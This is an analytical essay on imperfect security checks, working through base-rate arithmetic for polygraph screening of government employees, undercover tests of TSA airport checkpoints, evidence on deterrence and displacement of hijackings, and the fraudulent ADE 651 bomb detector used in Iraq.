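Examiners get little feedback on their accuracy. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) recounts that one examiner told Minnesota legislators in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had never been shown to be wrong. Investigators tend to use the polygraph when other evidence is weak, and they seldom look further once they have a result. Some people who fail then confess, which confirms the examiner's judgment, but guilty people who pass have no reason to tell the examiner about the mistake.

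People can deliberately alter every bodily response that the polygraph measures, and spies have strong reason to learn how. The council asked federal agencies for classified research on such countermeasures and received none. It also found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph adds anything to what other methods already reveal, so there was no measured value for *s* in the earlier formula, the share of otherwise missed threats that a check catches.

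### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In its best-known calculation, the National Research Council assumed 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than any polygraph could achieve in the field. A threshold set to catch eight of the ten spies would also flag at least 1,664 loyal employees, so fewer than one in 200 of the people who failed would be spies.

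A flag from the same test is much more likely to be correct in a criminal investigation. With an index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars, the test flags about 12% of truthful people. If police use it on 1,000 suspects, half of them guilty, it flags 250 guilty people and about 58 innocent ones, so 81% of the flags are correct. Among the 10,000 employees, it flags five spies and nearly 1,200 loyal staff, so only 0.4% of the flags are correct. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, so a detective's good experience with polygraphs is little evidence of how well they perform in screening.

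In the screening case, a flag raises the probability that an employee is a spy about fourfold, which could be useful if follow-up investigations were cheap and reliable. But investigators have to examine more than 200 people for each spy the test catches, and the council doubted that they would always recognise the spy.

### Has later research changed the picture?

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), revisited the council's findings and concluded that they still held. They were responding to polygraph supporters who put the accuracy of the standard technique at 90% or better. Other researchers have since pooled 138 datasets and reached a more favorable conclusion, that the technique can be accurate and that laboratory results carry over to real cases. They also acknowledged problems in the polygraph profession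 that lower the technique's accuracy in the field.

Cumming reports that the American Polygraph Association, the main professional body, cites 80 research projects that found accuracy between 80% and 98%. The Association concedes that most of them concerned specific incidents, but sees no reason to expect accuracy to be substantially lower in screening.

If the supporters are right, and their percentages apply equally to liars and truthful people, a 90% accurate test catches nine of the ten spies and wrongly flags 999 loyal employees. At 98%, it catches nearly all ten and wrongly flags about 200, so roughly one flag in 21 is correct. An agency could then investigate everyone it flags, and screening would be easy to defend. But nothing published since 2003 comes close to showing that 98%, the top of the association's own range, holds up with vague questions, nervous employees and spies who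 have practised.

### Suspicious and friendly thresholds

An agency that can't make the test more accurate can still choose which error it prefers. The council called a threshold "suspicious" if it catches most liars but raises many false alarms, and "friendly" if it clears most innocent people but also most liars. The table shows both thresholds, using the council's figures for a workforce with ten spies in 10,000.

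| Accuracy index | Loyal staff flagged if the test catches 8 of 10 spies | Share of spies caught if it flags 3% of staff | Share of spies caught if it flags 1% of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,664 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 3,616 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 5,072 | 14% | 7% |

Federal agencies seem to have chosen friendly thresholds. The Defense Department reported that in 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, 290 people, or about 3%, had significant reactions or volunteered substantive information. If the true index was 0.80, a spy who took that test had about a 75% chance of passing. The FBI's director said in 2002 that results remained unresolved for fewer than 1% of 700 staff, which suggests an even friendlier threshold.

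A pass on these terms provides almost no information. An employee in the example has a 10 in 10,000 chance of being a spy before the test, and still has about an 8 in 10,000 chance after a pass at the Defense Department's rate, with an index of 0.80.

So the agencies had largely avoided the false alarms by giving up most of the detection. That can be sensible, but only if the test is useful in some other way.

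### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of polygraph screening say that people who expect the machine to expose them may decide not to spy or not to apply for the job, and that others confess when they arrive for the test. Mauriello told Michigan Public that he has had more people confess before he attached the sensors than after, and he thinks the polygraph works best as a prompt for disclosure. A congressional research office found in 1983 that security officials at the National Security Agency cared more about what people admitted during the examination than about the result. In 2000 a panel of experts convened by the House intelligence committee called the polygraph an "essential element" of counterintelligence at the weapons laboratories, though it accepted that the results weren't definitive.

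The National Research Council found many anecdotes about admissions but no direct scientific evidence that the polygraph helps to elicit them. It also found no evidence that a real polygraph draws out more confessions than an inert machine that people believe is a polygraph. If an inert machine would work as well, the confessions are a reason to keep the interview and the appearance of a test, but they have no bearing on whether the charts can be trusted.

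Agencies were also vague about what success meant, judging the test sometimes by whether it detected major violations and sometimes by whether it produced admissions of any size. A programme can collect hundreds of admissions about documents taken home by mistake while every spy passes. The agencies didn't keep records in a form that would let anyone check whether this was happening.

The evidence on deterrence was just as thin, although the council thought random tests probably deter more than tests at fixed intervals. In the previous section's example, deterrence accounted for most of a weak check's value, so this lack of evidence seriously weakens the case for keeping the polygraph.

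Deterrence works best if potential spies overrate the polygraph, but security suffers if the officials who run the programme overrate it too. Those officials take polygraphs themselves and hear the same stories about them as everyone else. A foreign intelligence service can read the council's review, so the employees most likely to believe in the machine are probably those without professional help in beating it. This makes the polygraph a more plausible deterrent to careless or opportunistic offenders than to a recruited agent.

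### What the errors cost

The clearest account of the damage from false alarms concerns the CIA. A commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, reported in 2002 that the agency had at one point accumulated "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases". The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and the commission described the effect on morale as devastating. Their careers stopped because the agency could not clear them, without anyone having to prove wrongdoing.

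Such losses also weaken security. The National Research Council noted that the government loses more by turning away a nuclear physicist than by turning away an applicant for a baggage-screening job, because physicists are harder to replace. Losing someone already trained is also a greater loss than rejecting a candidate. Even people who never fail the test may leave or decline to apply because they don't want their livelihood to depend on it. In a 1999 passage that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, a group of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, predicted that if the Energy Department introduced polygraph testing, "national security is likely to decrease".

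Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, is the usual example of a false pass. He passed routine polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. These misses alone don't show that the CIA would have been better off without the test, since he would then have faced one fewer obstacle. A false pass does extra damage when it makes someone less vigilant.

The council had reason to think that people became less vigilant about someone who had passed a polygraph. After talking to polygraph and counterintelligence officials at several agencies, including the FBI, it reported a widespread belief that a person who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. This is testimony about attitudes, and the council didn't measure how often a pass led anyone to drop an inquiry. But when thresholds let most people pass, as the agencies' do, the test catches few spies, and even an occasional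 drop in vigilance could do more harm than catching them does good.

The council judged that Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, would probably have got through three polygraph tests if he had taken them during 15 years of spying. The FBI never gave him one, and after his arrest in 2001 many people concluded that it should have. By the table's figures, if each test flagged 1% of staff and had an index of 0.80, one test would have had a 13% chance of catching him and three tests would have had a 34% chance between them. The chance over three tests passes one half only with an index of 0.90, where it is 66%. These figures may be too high, because they assume that the tests are independent, and a man calm enough to pass once could well be calm enough to pass three times.

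The Ames and Hanssen cases can't settle whether the polygraph deters spying. Both men are famous because they spied and got caught. If another officer thought about selling secrets in 1985 and decided against it for fear of the polygraph, there would be no record of that decision.

### What Congress and the agencies did

Congress restricted private employers first. Cumming explains that the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally stopped them from screening job applicants by polygraph. The act exempted federal, state and local governments as employers, and let the federal government test many defence and intelligence contractors. Exempting the employers that spies are most likely to target makes some sense, because an undetected spy can do far more harm than a dishonest shop assistant. But spies are also a far smaller share of the people tested, which makes national security the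 harder setting for the test.

After Hanssen's arrest, the Webster commission recommended more polygraph screening at the FBI, aimed at the staff who could do the most damage. It also said nobody should suffer adverse action based on a polygraph alone, which the National Research Council endorsed. The council objected, however, to the commission's claim that testing fewer people would minimise the risk of false positives. Testing a tenth as many people produces about a tenth as many false alarms, but a loyal employee who is tested is just as likely to fail.

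A second commission, led by the former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, looked at the Energy Department's laboratories and proposed cutting polygraph screening back to people with access to the most sensitive secrets. It also recommended management and technical changes that would make espionage harder to carry out and easier to notice. The council liked the emphasis on such changes because they limit the damage from a spy whom the polygraph misses, but it complained that neither commission had dealt directly with false passes.

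The Energy Department expanded its own polygraph programme quickly but was slow to cut it back. Testing began in March 1999 with about 800 people in high-risk programmes, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Congress ordered an expansion to 13,000 that autumn and widened the programme again the next year, although the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, had said that testing 800 would be enough. Weapons scientists protested throughout.

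The programme continued after the council's verdict. In April 2003 Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, proposed to keep screening, arguing that the department used results only to trigger further investigation. Senator Jeff Bingaman replied that the real danger was the false confidence such an inaccurate technique could create. By September the deputy secretary was recommending a cut in the number of people screened, from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The final rule, in October 2006, limited mandatory tests to five specific causes, such as signs of an unreported relationship with a foreign power. The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people over the following year.

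This narrowing followed the evidence reasonably well, because testing people already under some suspicion raises the base rate and lets the examiner ask about something specific. But the department kept some screening as a deterrent by including selection for a random evaluation among the five "causes."

### The leak inquiries of 2025 and 2026

In 1983 President Reagan authorised every federal agency to use polygraphs against leaks, then withdrew the order after protests and a critical review. The practice returned on a large scale in 2025. The FBI confirmed that April that it was testing staff to find people who had talked to the press, and the Department of Homeland Security said that it could, should and would polygraph its personnel, as Michigan Public reported. In October the trade site ClearanceJobs (2025) described a possible expansion of testing at the Pentagon, prompted by leaks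 of information that was sensitive but not always classified.

A leak inquiry suits the polygraph better than routine screening in some respects, because the examiner can ask directly about a known event and only a limited number of people had the information. The base rate can still be low. Loving (2026), relaying the New York Times in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, reports that in August 2026 investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, the military's central planning body, over reports about a munitions shortage. If one of the 50 was the source, the base rate was 2%. With an index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of all liars, a flag would be right about 8% of the time.

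CBS News (2026), in *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, reported that several dozen people took tests in the inquiry and that, according to two of its sources, nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media. At the setting just described, the test should wrongly flag about six of 50 honest people, and the chance of flagging none is about 1 in 500. Either the examiners used a much more lenient threshold or they explained away early reactions after follow-up questions. If the threshold was as lenient as the FBI's in 2002, a leaker would have had about an 87% chance of passing, so the investigators learned very little about who was responsible.

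The tests may still frighten people out of talking to reporters, but a test that discourages staff from leaking information about missile stockpiles can also discourage them from criticising their boss. According to Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, FBI examiners reportedly asked one senior employee about negative remarks concerning the bureau's director, Kash Patel. In May 2026 the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, in *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026), recorded reports that Patel had ordered tests for over two dozen people, including his own bodyguards, after unflattering coverage. Patel told the Senate that he doesn't order polygraph tests.

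Officials have also made exceptions to routine screening. ProPublica reported in *FBI Director Kash Patel Waived Polygraph Security Screening for Dan Bongino* that Patel excused three senior staff. Senior staff would be the last people to exempt if a pass were necessary for safe access to secrets.

In July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing an AI system to improve on the polygraph, but by October it was unclear whether the plan had survived (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). Critics told Sternstein that reading speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific support and would compound the errors. The council's arithmetic applies to any lie detector, so developers would have to show a large gain in accuracy. With an accuracy index of 0.90 and ten spies among 10,000 employees, an AI system that caught eight of the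 spies would flag the same 1,664 loyal people.

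## Does a checkpoint that misses most weapons deter attackers or divert them?

Deterrence and displacement are easier to study in airport screening than in polygraph screening because researchers can count hijackings. After American airports began searching every passenger in January 1973, hijackings fell sharply, and some terrorists seem to have turned to kidnapping and assassination. It is less clear whether modern checkpoints still have either effect, because undercover testers have gotten most of their weapons through and some attackers now expect to die.

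### What the undercover tests found

Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA officers in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Two years later, Kerley and Cook (2017) reported in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* that a source who knew the results of a new round had answered "You are in the ballpark" when asked whether the failure rate was 80%.

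Both numbers come from unnamed people because the TSA classifies as secret its test results, any comparison between rounds, and any specific weakness the testers find. John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, was responsible for the 2015 tests but could describe in public only how his staff ran them. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, testimony to a House committee, said that they tested eight airports of different sizes, some with private screeners, and that the results were consistent across all of them.

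The testers were auditors from Roth's office with no special training. Homeland Security officials had implied otherwise, according to The Washington Times (2015). The TSA had used a similar defence in 2013, when its head, John Pistole, described the testers at the time as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit.

With only 70 attempts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 88% to 99%, assuming the attempts were a random sample. If both leaks are right, the checkpoints went from catching one weapon in 23 to about one in five, a big improvement that was easy to miss in the headlines. But the two rounds may have tested different things. Roth (2016), in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, describes the 2015 round as covering the body scanners' detection software and the screeners' performance, so its miss rate may not apply to guns in bags.

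The TSA also runs thousands of its own covert tests, and many have made its officers look better at detection than they are. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared the results local airport staff recorded with those of visiting headquarters teams testing the same scenarios. The data covered about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, the visiting teams recorded lower detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded the limit in the TSA's own standard for reliable data. For checked baggage, the results were close enough to meet the standard.

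Officers passed every locally run test that GAO watched and failed many of those run by the visiting teams. GAO's staff saw likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, an officer explained that screeners often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Zenko writes in *How Not to Red Team* that airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise, and made do with new hires, FBI staff and members of the National Guard. An outside contractor had found in 2015 that officers did worse when strangers tested them, but the TSA still reported the local rates to the White House budget office as a measure of its officers' performance.

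The TSA's Inspection office ran better tests in a separate programme. It chose airports at random, gave testers detailed cover stories and left after one round of simultaneous tests, because word spreads between checkpoints. In one scenario, it tried 280 times to get assembled bombs through in carry-on bags. The government therefore probably has a decent estimate of how often its officers miss certain devices, but it hasn't made that estimate public.

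### From a test to a real attack

A covert test measures how often officers miss a particular item, hidden in a particular way, on a person who has nothing to fear from being caught. A real attacker might be easier to catch, since they may look nervous or hide a home-made bomb badly. If the attacker is on a watch list, officers will carry out a fuller search, which finds more. The TSA left such searches out of its comparison for that reason.

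A real attacker might also do better than the testers by looking for the weakest route. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios that used the faster lanes for pre-approved travellers. Only one of the 30 scenarios in its main testing programme the following year involved those lanes.

The number of guns that officers find each week is also weak evidence of how many get through. Many of these guns belong to travellers who forgot to take them out of a bag, and an officer is more likely to notice a gun that nobody has tried to hide. Applying the testers' miss rate to the number found would therefore give too high an estimate.

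Even an exact miss rate would describe only one of the obstacles in Stewart and Mueller's model. Intelligence work is another, and it stopped the 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives, which Roth says screening could not have detected. But the checkpoint matters most against people whom nobody is watching, and Roth warned against relying too much on intelligence. Of the 19 hijackers on September 11, 17 were unknown to the intelligence agencies, and two years before the Boston Marathon bombing, the FBI had judged one of the bombers not to be a terrorist threat.

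### Arrest and confiscation

In *The Two Classes of Airport Contraband*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) argues that a checkpoint can miss most guns and still deter people from carrying them. Someone caught with a gun has to deal with the police and may go to prison, but someone caught with an oversized bottle loses only the bottle and can come back with another. Schneier concludes that a decent chance of arrest is enough to deter a terrorist, while confiscation alone would have to work every time to stop one.

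If officers stop 99% of dangerous bottles but let the carriers go, an attacker who keeps trying has a better than even chance of getting one through within 69 attempts. If officers arrest the carriers instead, the attacker has a 1% chance of ever succeeding.

Avenhaus's rule about miss rates and sanctions, from the discussion of the inspection game, limits this argument. A checkpoint that misses 80% of weapons deters an attacker only if arrest is more than four times as bad for the attacker as success is good. At the 2015 miss rate, arrest has to be more than 22 times as bad. Schneier recognised this limit when the 2015 results leaked. *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015) called a 95% failure rate bad because "you can build a plot around sneaking something past the TSA."

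A reader, Michael Ash, had objected to the 2008 argument on other grounds. A group could send many members through security with guns, at different airports, and might need only a few to succeed. That would work if an arrest at one airport changed nothing at the others. But if an arrest leads police to the rest of the group, a large plot becomes easier to stop than a lone attacker. The last column shows this for the case where officers are equally likely to catch each member.

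| Share of weapons missed | How many times worse arrest must be than success is good | Chance of catching at least one of five attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 | 97% |
| 80% | more than 4 | 67% |
| 96% (67 of 70) | more than 22 | 20% |

Another reader pointed out in 2015 that suicide attackers expect to die if they succeed, so the threat of arrest might not worry them. But some may dread failing their cause and spending 40 years in a cell. Nobody knows how common that is, and it would be reckless to assume that attackers consider prison 22 times as bad as success is good.

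Schneier's case against confiscation applies to people who plan attacks. Taking a knife from a passenger who never meant to attack anyone may still prevent a stabbing if he later loses his temper. This effect doesn't depend on deterrence, and it is a reason to keep some confiscation rules.

Planners can also switch methods. *Time to Show Bottle and Tackle the Real Issues* (Schneier, 2008) describes how terrorists used box cutters after officers took away guns and bombs, then hid explosives in shoes, then turned to liquids. Schneier calls this a dumb game because each ban deals with the previous tactic. The bans may be more useful than he suggests if each new method works less well than the one before. The shoe bomb of 2001 and the underwear bomb of 2009 both failed to bring down an aircraft. Pushing attackers towards unreliable bombs saves lives even if it doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

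### Cockpit doors and passengers who fight back

Rahmanan (2026) interviewed Schneier and Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, for *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, a Newsweek article marking the TSA's 25th anniversary on 19 November 2026. Schneier said the most important improvements since 2001 were reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. He dismissed much of the rest as "security theater", his term for measures that look protective but aren't. Price replied that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way, and that future attackers could bring guns or explosives rather than the knives the September 11 hijackers brought.

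People disagree about this partly because they have different attacks in mind. A locked cockpit door helps against someone who wants to fly the aircraft into a building, but it can't stop a bomb in the cabin. Locked doors are therefore a good argument for relaxing the rules on small knives, but not for relaxing the search for explosives.

Secure cockpit doors may also help a weak checkpoint deter hijackers, because they reduce what a hijacker can gain by getting a weapon aboard. Without the doors, a checkpoint that misses 80% of weapons would deter only someone for whom arrest is more than four times as bad as that gain is good. If the doors cut the gain by three quarters, the same checkpoint could deter someone for whom arrest is only slightly worse than the original gain was good.

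The TSA defended itself by telling Newsweek that its officers had found a knife in a toothpaste tube in Dallas and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter in Indianapolis. Somebody had clearly tried to hide these things, but that doesn't mean they planned an attack. Price made the better argument that hijackings of American airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government made screening universal. He also wants newer tests before anyone judges today's checkpoints, which is fair, since the leaked failure rates are nine and eleven years old.

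Neither man proposed abolishing checkpoints. Schneier prefers federal screeners to poorly paid contractors and objects to particular rules, such as those on shoes and liquids.

### Hijackings after 1973

The fall in hijackings that Price mentioned is the best evidence that airport screening deters anyone. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), the economist William Landes tried to work out how much of the fall was due to screening. He counted 124 hijackings of American airliners between 1968 and 1972, including failed attempts. Airports began searching all passengers and their carry-on bags on 5 January 1973. He counted one hijacking that year and ten more by the autumn of 1976.

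Hijackings would have fallen somewhat even without screening. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Cuba had already lost much of its appeal as Americans learned how it treated hijackers, and the share of hijackers who wanted to go there fell from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972. Hijackers had also given up on parachuting away with a ransom, as a man using the name D. B. Cooper did with $200,000 in late 1971. Seventeen imitators failed, and nobody tried it after 1972.

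Landes used data through 1972 to estimate how the number of hijackings responded to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and sentence length. He then predicted how many hijackings there would have been from 1973 to 1976 without universal screening and with the chance of capture still at its 1972 level. The model predicted between 41 and 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place, although Landes gives the upper figure as 67 in his conclusions.

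He attributed about 55% of the prevented hijackings to people staying away because officers might find their weapons before boarding, and the rest to a higher chance of capture once a hijacking had started. Screening may have raised that chance too, since a hijacker who had passed a search was more likely to be bluffing about having a bomb. Police caught every hijacker in the years after screening began.

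Landes also considered whether hijacking was a fad that had passed. Hijackings outside the United States rose and fell at about the same time, with 174 from 1968 to 1972 and 56 in the following years. He used these foreign hijackings as a measure of the fad and estimated that halving them would have cut American hijackings in the peak years by 15 to 19%, while raising the chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have cut American hijackings by 55 to 63%.

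This doesn't completely isolate the checkpoint's effect, because the effects of anything else new in 1973 that the model left out would be attributed to screening. Still, hijackings fell sharply, from about 25 a year to about three, and the drop began when universal screening did, so screening very likely had a substantial effect.

Landes put the extra security cost of screening at $194 million in 1974 dollars, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking deterred, not counting passengers' time. By his calculation, screening was worth its cost only if being hijacked was at least as bad for the average passenger as losing between about $77,000 and $219,000.

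### Were the early checkpoints weak ones?

Koerner writes in *The Year of the Skyjacker* that in 1972 passengers could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, and that airlines checked very few of them with metal detectors. In *Task force deterrence of air piracy*, Reighard and Dailey (1978) describe the government's earlier screening system, which combined a metal detector with a behavioural profile to pick out possible hijackers. Landes was therefore comparing searches of every passenger with a system that searched very few.

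That comparison is useful to someone who wants to abolish checkpoints, but much less so to someone deciding whether to add a new scanner or drop an old rule. Landes also had no measure of how many weapons the 1973 checkpoints missed. If they missed most of them, his results show that a weak check can deter strongly. But if they caught most of the guns that hijackers then carried, we can learn little from his results about a checkpoint that misses 80 or 95%.

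The hijackers also differed from suicide bombers. Many wanted a free trip or a ransom, so they needed to survive and stay out of prison. Some were mentally ill, but they don't seem to have been harder to deter than the others. Courts sent 15 of the 60 hijackers caught before 1973 to mental institutions, and 2 of the 12 caught afterwards, though 12 is too few to settle the matter. A suicide bomber with a non-metallic explosive is less likely to be caught by a metal detector and may be less afraid of arrest.

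### Kidnappings instead of hijackings

Some attackers responded to airport screening by attacking elsewhere. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. It tracked several kinds of attack together, so it could detect a rise in one kind when a policy reduced another. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. When governments fortified embassies, terrorists seized fewer buildings but assassinated more people.

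This is compatible with Landes's findings, because the offenders wanted different things. A man who wanted a free flight to Havana could not get one by kidnapping an ambassador, but a terrorist group that wanted publicity or the release of prisoners could get them from many kinds of attack. Displacement should therefore be greatest among attackers whose goals depend least on aircraft.

In 2006, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley reviewed five studies of airport security for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention practices, they found that tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. When they combined all the attacks, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

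At face value, about one other attack replaced each hijacking, but the evidence is too weak for so exact a conclusion. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they were partly measuring the same events. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a real effect in either direction.

The review also counts every attack equally. Many hijackings to Cuba hurt nobody, while assassinations kill people, so displacement in the 1970s may have made matters worse. But the 2001 hijackings killed thousands, and a government might now accept one extra kidnapping for each hijacking it prevents, especially if cockpit doors alone can't prevent hijackings. In the earlier formula, the difference in harm is the difference between *M*, the loss from a displaced attack, and *L*, the loss from a successful attack at the protected site.

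The review doesn't cover the measures that the TSA has introduced, because the reviewers found no recent evaluations of airport security since 2001.

### Travellers who drive instead

Checkpoints also divert innocent people, some of them onto the roads. American airports introduced new security measures at different times in 2002. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) compared passenger numbers at airports that had started screening all checked bags with numbers at airports that hadn't. Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys at an airport by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. Passengers changing planes at the same airports didn't have to go through security again, and their numbers didn't fall, so some other local change is unlikely to have caused the drop.

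The fall in passenger numbers came from screening checked bags, which meant an extra queue in most airports. The federal takeover of passenger checkpoints had little effect. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if airports removed the checkpoints.

Blalock and colleagues also made what they called a "very rough" estimate of road deaths. They calculated that baggage screening led to 3.2 million fewer trips in the last quarter of 2002, each of which would have averaged 2.7 flights. In separate work on driving after September 11, they had estimated that every million fewer boardings led to 15 more road deaths. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 129 additional deaths.

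That figure is probably much too high, even for the quarter in question, because the calculation applied the 6% fall to all of the country's air traffic. By the paper's own dates, 33 of the 50 busiest airports didn't start screening checked bags until 1 January 2003, after the quarter had ended. The estimate makes more sense as the toll from a full quarter with screening at every airport.

The estimate of 129 extra deaths also implies an unlikely amount of driving. American roads had about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2002. At that rate, 129 extra deaths would require 8.6 billion extra miles, or about 2,700 miles for each lost trip, which is longer than the median round trip by air in the paper's data. The biggest falls in passenger numbers were on trips of less than 500 miles each way, where driving is most practical. If every lost trip became an 800-mile round trip by car,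 there would be about 38 extra deaths a quarter, and fewer if some people stayed at home.

The figure of 15 deaths per million boardings may also include deaths unrelated to lost air travel. Schneier's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* quotes a 2004 study by Sivak and Flannagan, who estimated 1,018 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001. Most of the increase was on local roads, which they took as evidence that people were not simply driving to places they would otherwise have flown to.

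Despite these problems, the estimate grew as others repeated it. Schneier also quotes a book by Mueller and Stewart, who cite Blalock and colleagues for the claim that airport security led to 500 extra road deaths a year. Mueller and Stewart appear to have multiplied the figure for one quarter by four, which gives 516. They then applied the annual figure to a decade and put the cost at $32 billion. But Blalock and colleagues could not measure the effect beyond the first quarter of 2003, and expected passenger numbers to recover as airports made screening more convenient.

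Some drivers probably died because of baggage screening, and their deaths count toward *H*, the harm from a check, even though nobody wrongly flagged them. But 500 a year is far more than the evidence supports. Airports could also reduce this harm while still screening bags. A few had installed systems that screened bags out of sight after passengers handed them over at the ticket counter, which added no queue.

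### Should the failure rate be public?

Publishing a miss rate could weaken deterrence if attackers had thought the checkpoint was better than it is. Suppose arrest is twice as bad for an attacker as success is good. The attacker would stay away from a checkpoint believed to miss half of all weapons, but not from one known to miss 80%. Polygraphs have the same problem, because they deter people partly by being overrated.

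Nobody seems to have measured whether the leaks of 2015 and 2017 had this effect, and attacks are so rare that it would be hard to detect. Stewart and Mueller assumed 0.15 attempts a year, or one or two a decade. If a leak doubled that rate, we would expect about three attempts in the next decade, which could easily happen by chance even at the original rate.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In 2015 Roth complained that his office had spent years writing reports on some of the TSA's problems without the agency acknowledging any need to correct them. His auditors had found in 2014 that the TSA was no better at screening checked bags than in 2009, despite spending more than $550 million. In *Transparency at TSA*, Roth (2017) argued to Congress that oversight makes government better.

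The 2015 leak is weaker evidence for this than is often claimed. The department moved the TSA's acting head to another post the day ABC News published the story, and Zenko credits the disclosure with a series of reforms. But the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, had already ordered changes after seeing the preliminary results, so publicity wasn't the only cause. The pressure also didn't last. Between 2015 and September 2018, the TSA's Inspection office referred nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a new process for fixing them, and the agency had not formally resolved any of them.

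A failure rate is also less useful to an attacker than the details behind it. An attacker who knows that officers miss 80% of weapons knows the odds, but not which item to carry or where to hide it. The TSA could keep those details secret and still publish an overall rate, perhaps after a delay to fix the worst problems. If its checkpoints have improved since 2017, the present policy may weaken deterrence, because attackers can find only the old, bad figures. But the TSA would have to commit to a fixed publication schedule, since attackers could otherwise take a missing figure as a sign that the latest tests had gone badly.

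## Does a weak check make people less careful?

A weak check can make people less careful, but the size of the effect varies widely. Some officials treated a polygraph pass as clearance, though nobody measured how that affected their work. Even a small effect can matter. In the earlier worked example, a fall of only 2.6 percentage points in the other layers' detection rate (*c*) offset everything the weak check caught.

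A weak check can make people less careful in three ways. Cyclists who feel safe in a helmet might ride faster, which researchers call risk compensation. A hospital might employ fewer nurses on a ward because it has bought an alarm that monitors patients. And a parent might assume that a toy without a recall notice has passed a safety test, when nobody has tested it. Better information could correct the cyclists' and the parent's mistakes, but the ward would still have fewer nurses, even if everyone there distrusted the alarm.

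### A bomb detector that detected nothing

The ADE 651, which the British businessman James McCormick sold as a bomb detector, was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna and no battery. CBS News reported that Iraqi troops learned to shuffle their feet to charge it with static electricity. They then pointed it at a car and watched to see whether the antenna moved.

The design came from a gadget for finding lost golf balls. According to Tufts University's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam*, such devices cost about £2 each to assemble and usually sold for around £5,000. Iraq spent £53 million on at least 5,000 of them, and an American inspector general estimated that 75% of McCormick's revenue went on bribes. The Intercept's *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (2015) reports that McCormick told an employee who questioned the device that it did what it was designed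 to do: "It makes money".

Testers had already exposed a related wand, the MOLE. The National Institute of Justice's *Double Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System* reports that the wand located a small hidden quantity of explosive in six of 20 attempts, when guessing would have succeeded about five times. Twenty trials are too few to rule out a slight ability to detect explosives, but looking inside the ADE 651 ruled it out. Users inserted a card to choose which substance to look for. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Placebo bomb detectors* (2010) recounts how a Cambridge researcher cut open some of the cards and found only shop anti-theft tags, which could not store any information about a substance.

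Some Iraqi officials defended the wand anyway. Major General Jihad al-Jabiri, who led the Interior Ministry's work against explosives, told the New York Times in 2009, "Whether it's magic or scientific, what I care about is detecting bombs." A court later convicted him of taking bribes from the manufacturers. Nouri al-Maliki, then prime minister, said in 2013 that the wands worked 20 to 54% of the time if soldiers used them correctly (Salim and Morris, 2016, *A corrupt deal for security wands left Iraq vulnerable*). That defence is hard to disprove from experience, because every miss can be blamed on the soldier.

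Others used the wand without believing in it. A Baghdad policeman told reporters that he would use a mop to look for bombs if his superiors ordered him to. An army captain said that officials knew about the problem but wanted to show the public they had done something. Gulf Times' *Phony bomb detectors still being used in Iraq* reports both remarks and cites a military report that the wand and other security measures together had prevented only 19% of bombings in one area. Since the wand detected nothing, the other measures must have prevented nearly all of those bombings, apart from any the wand deterred.

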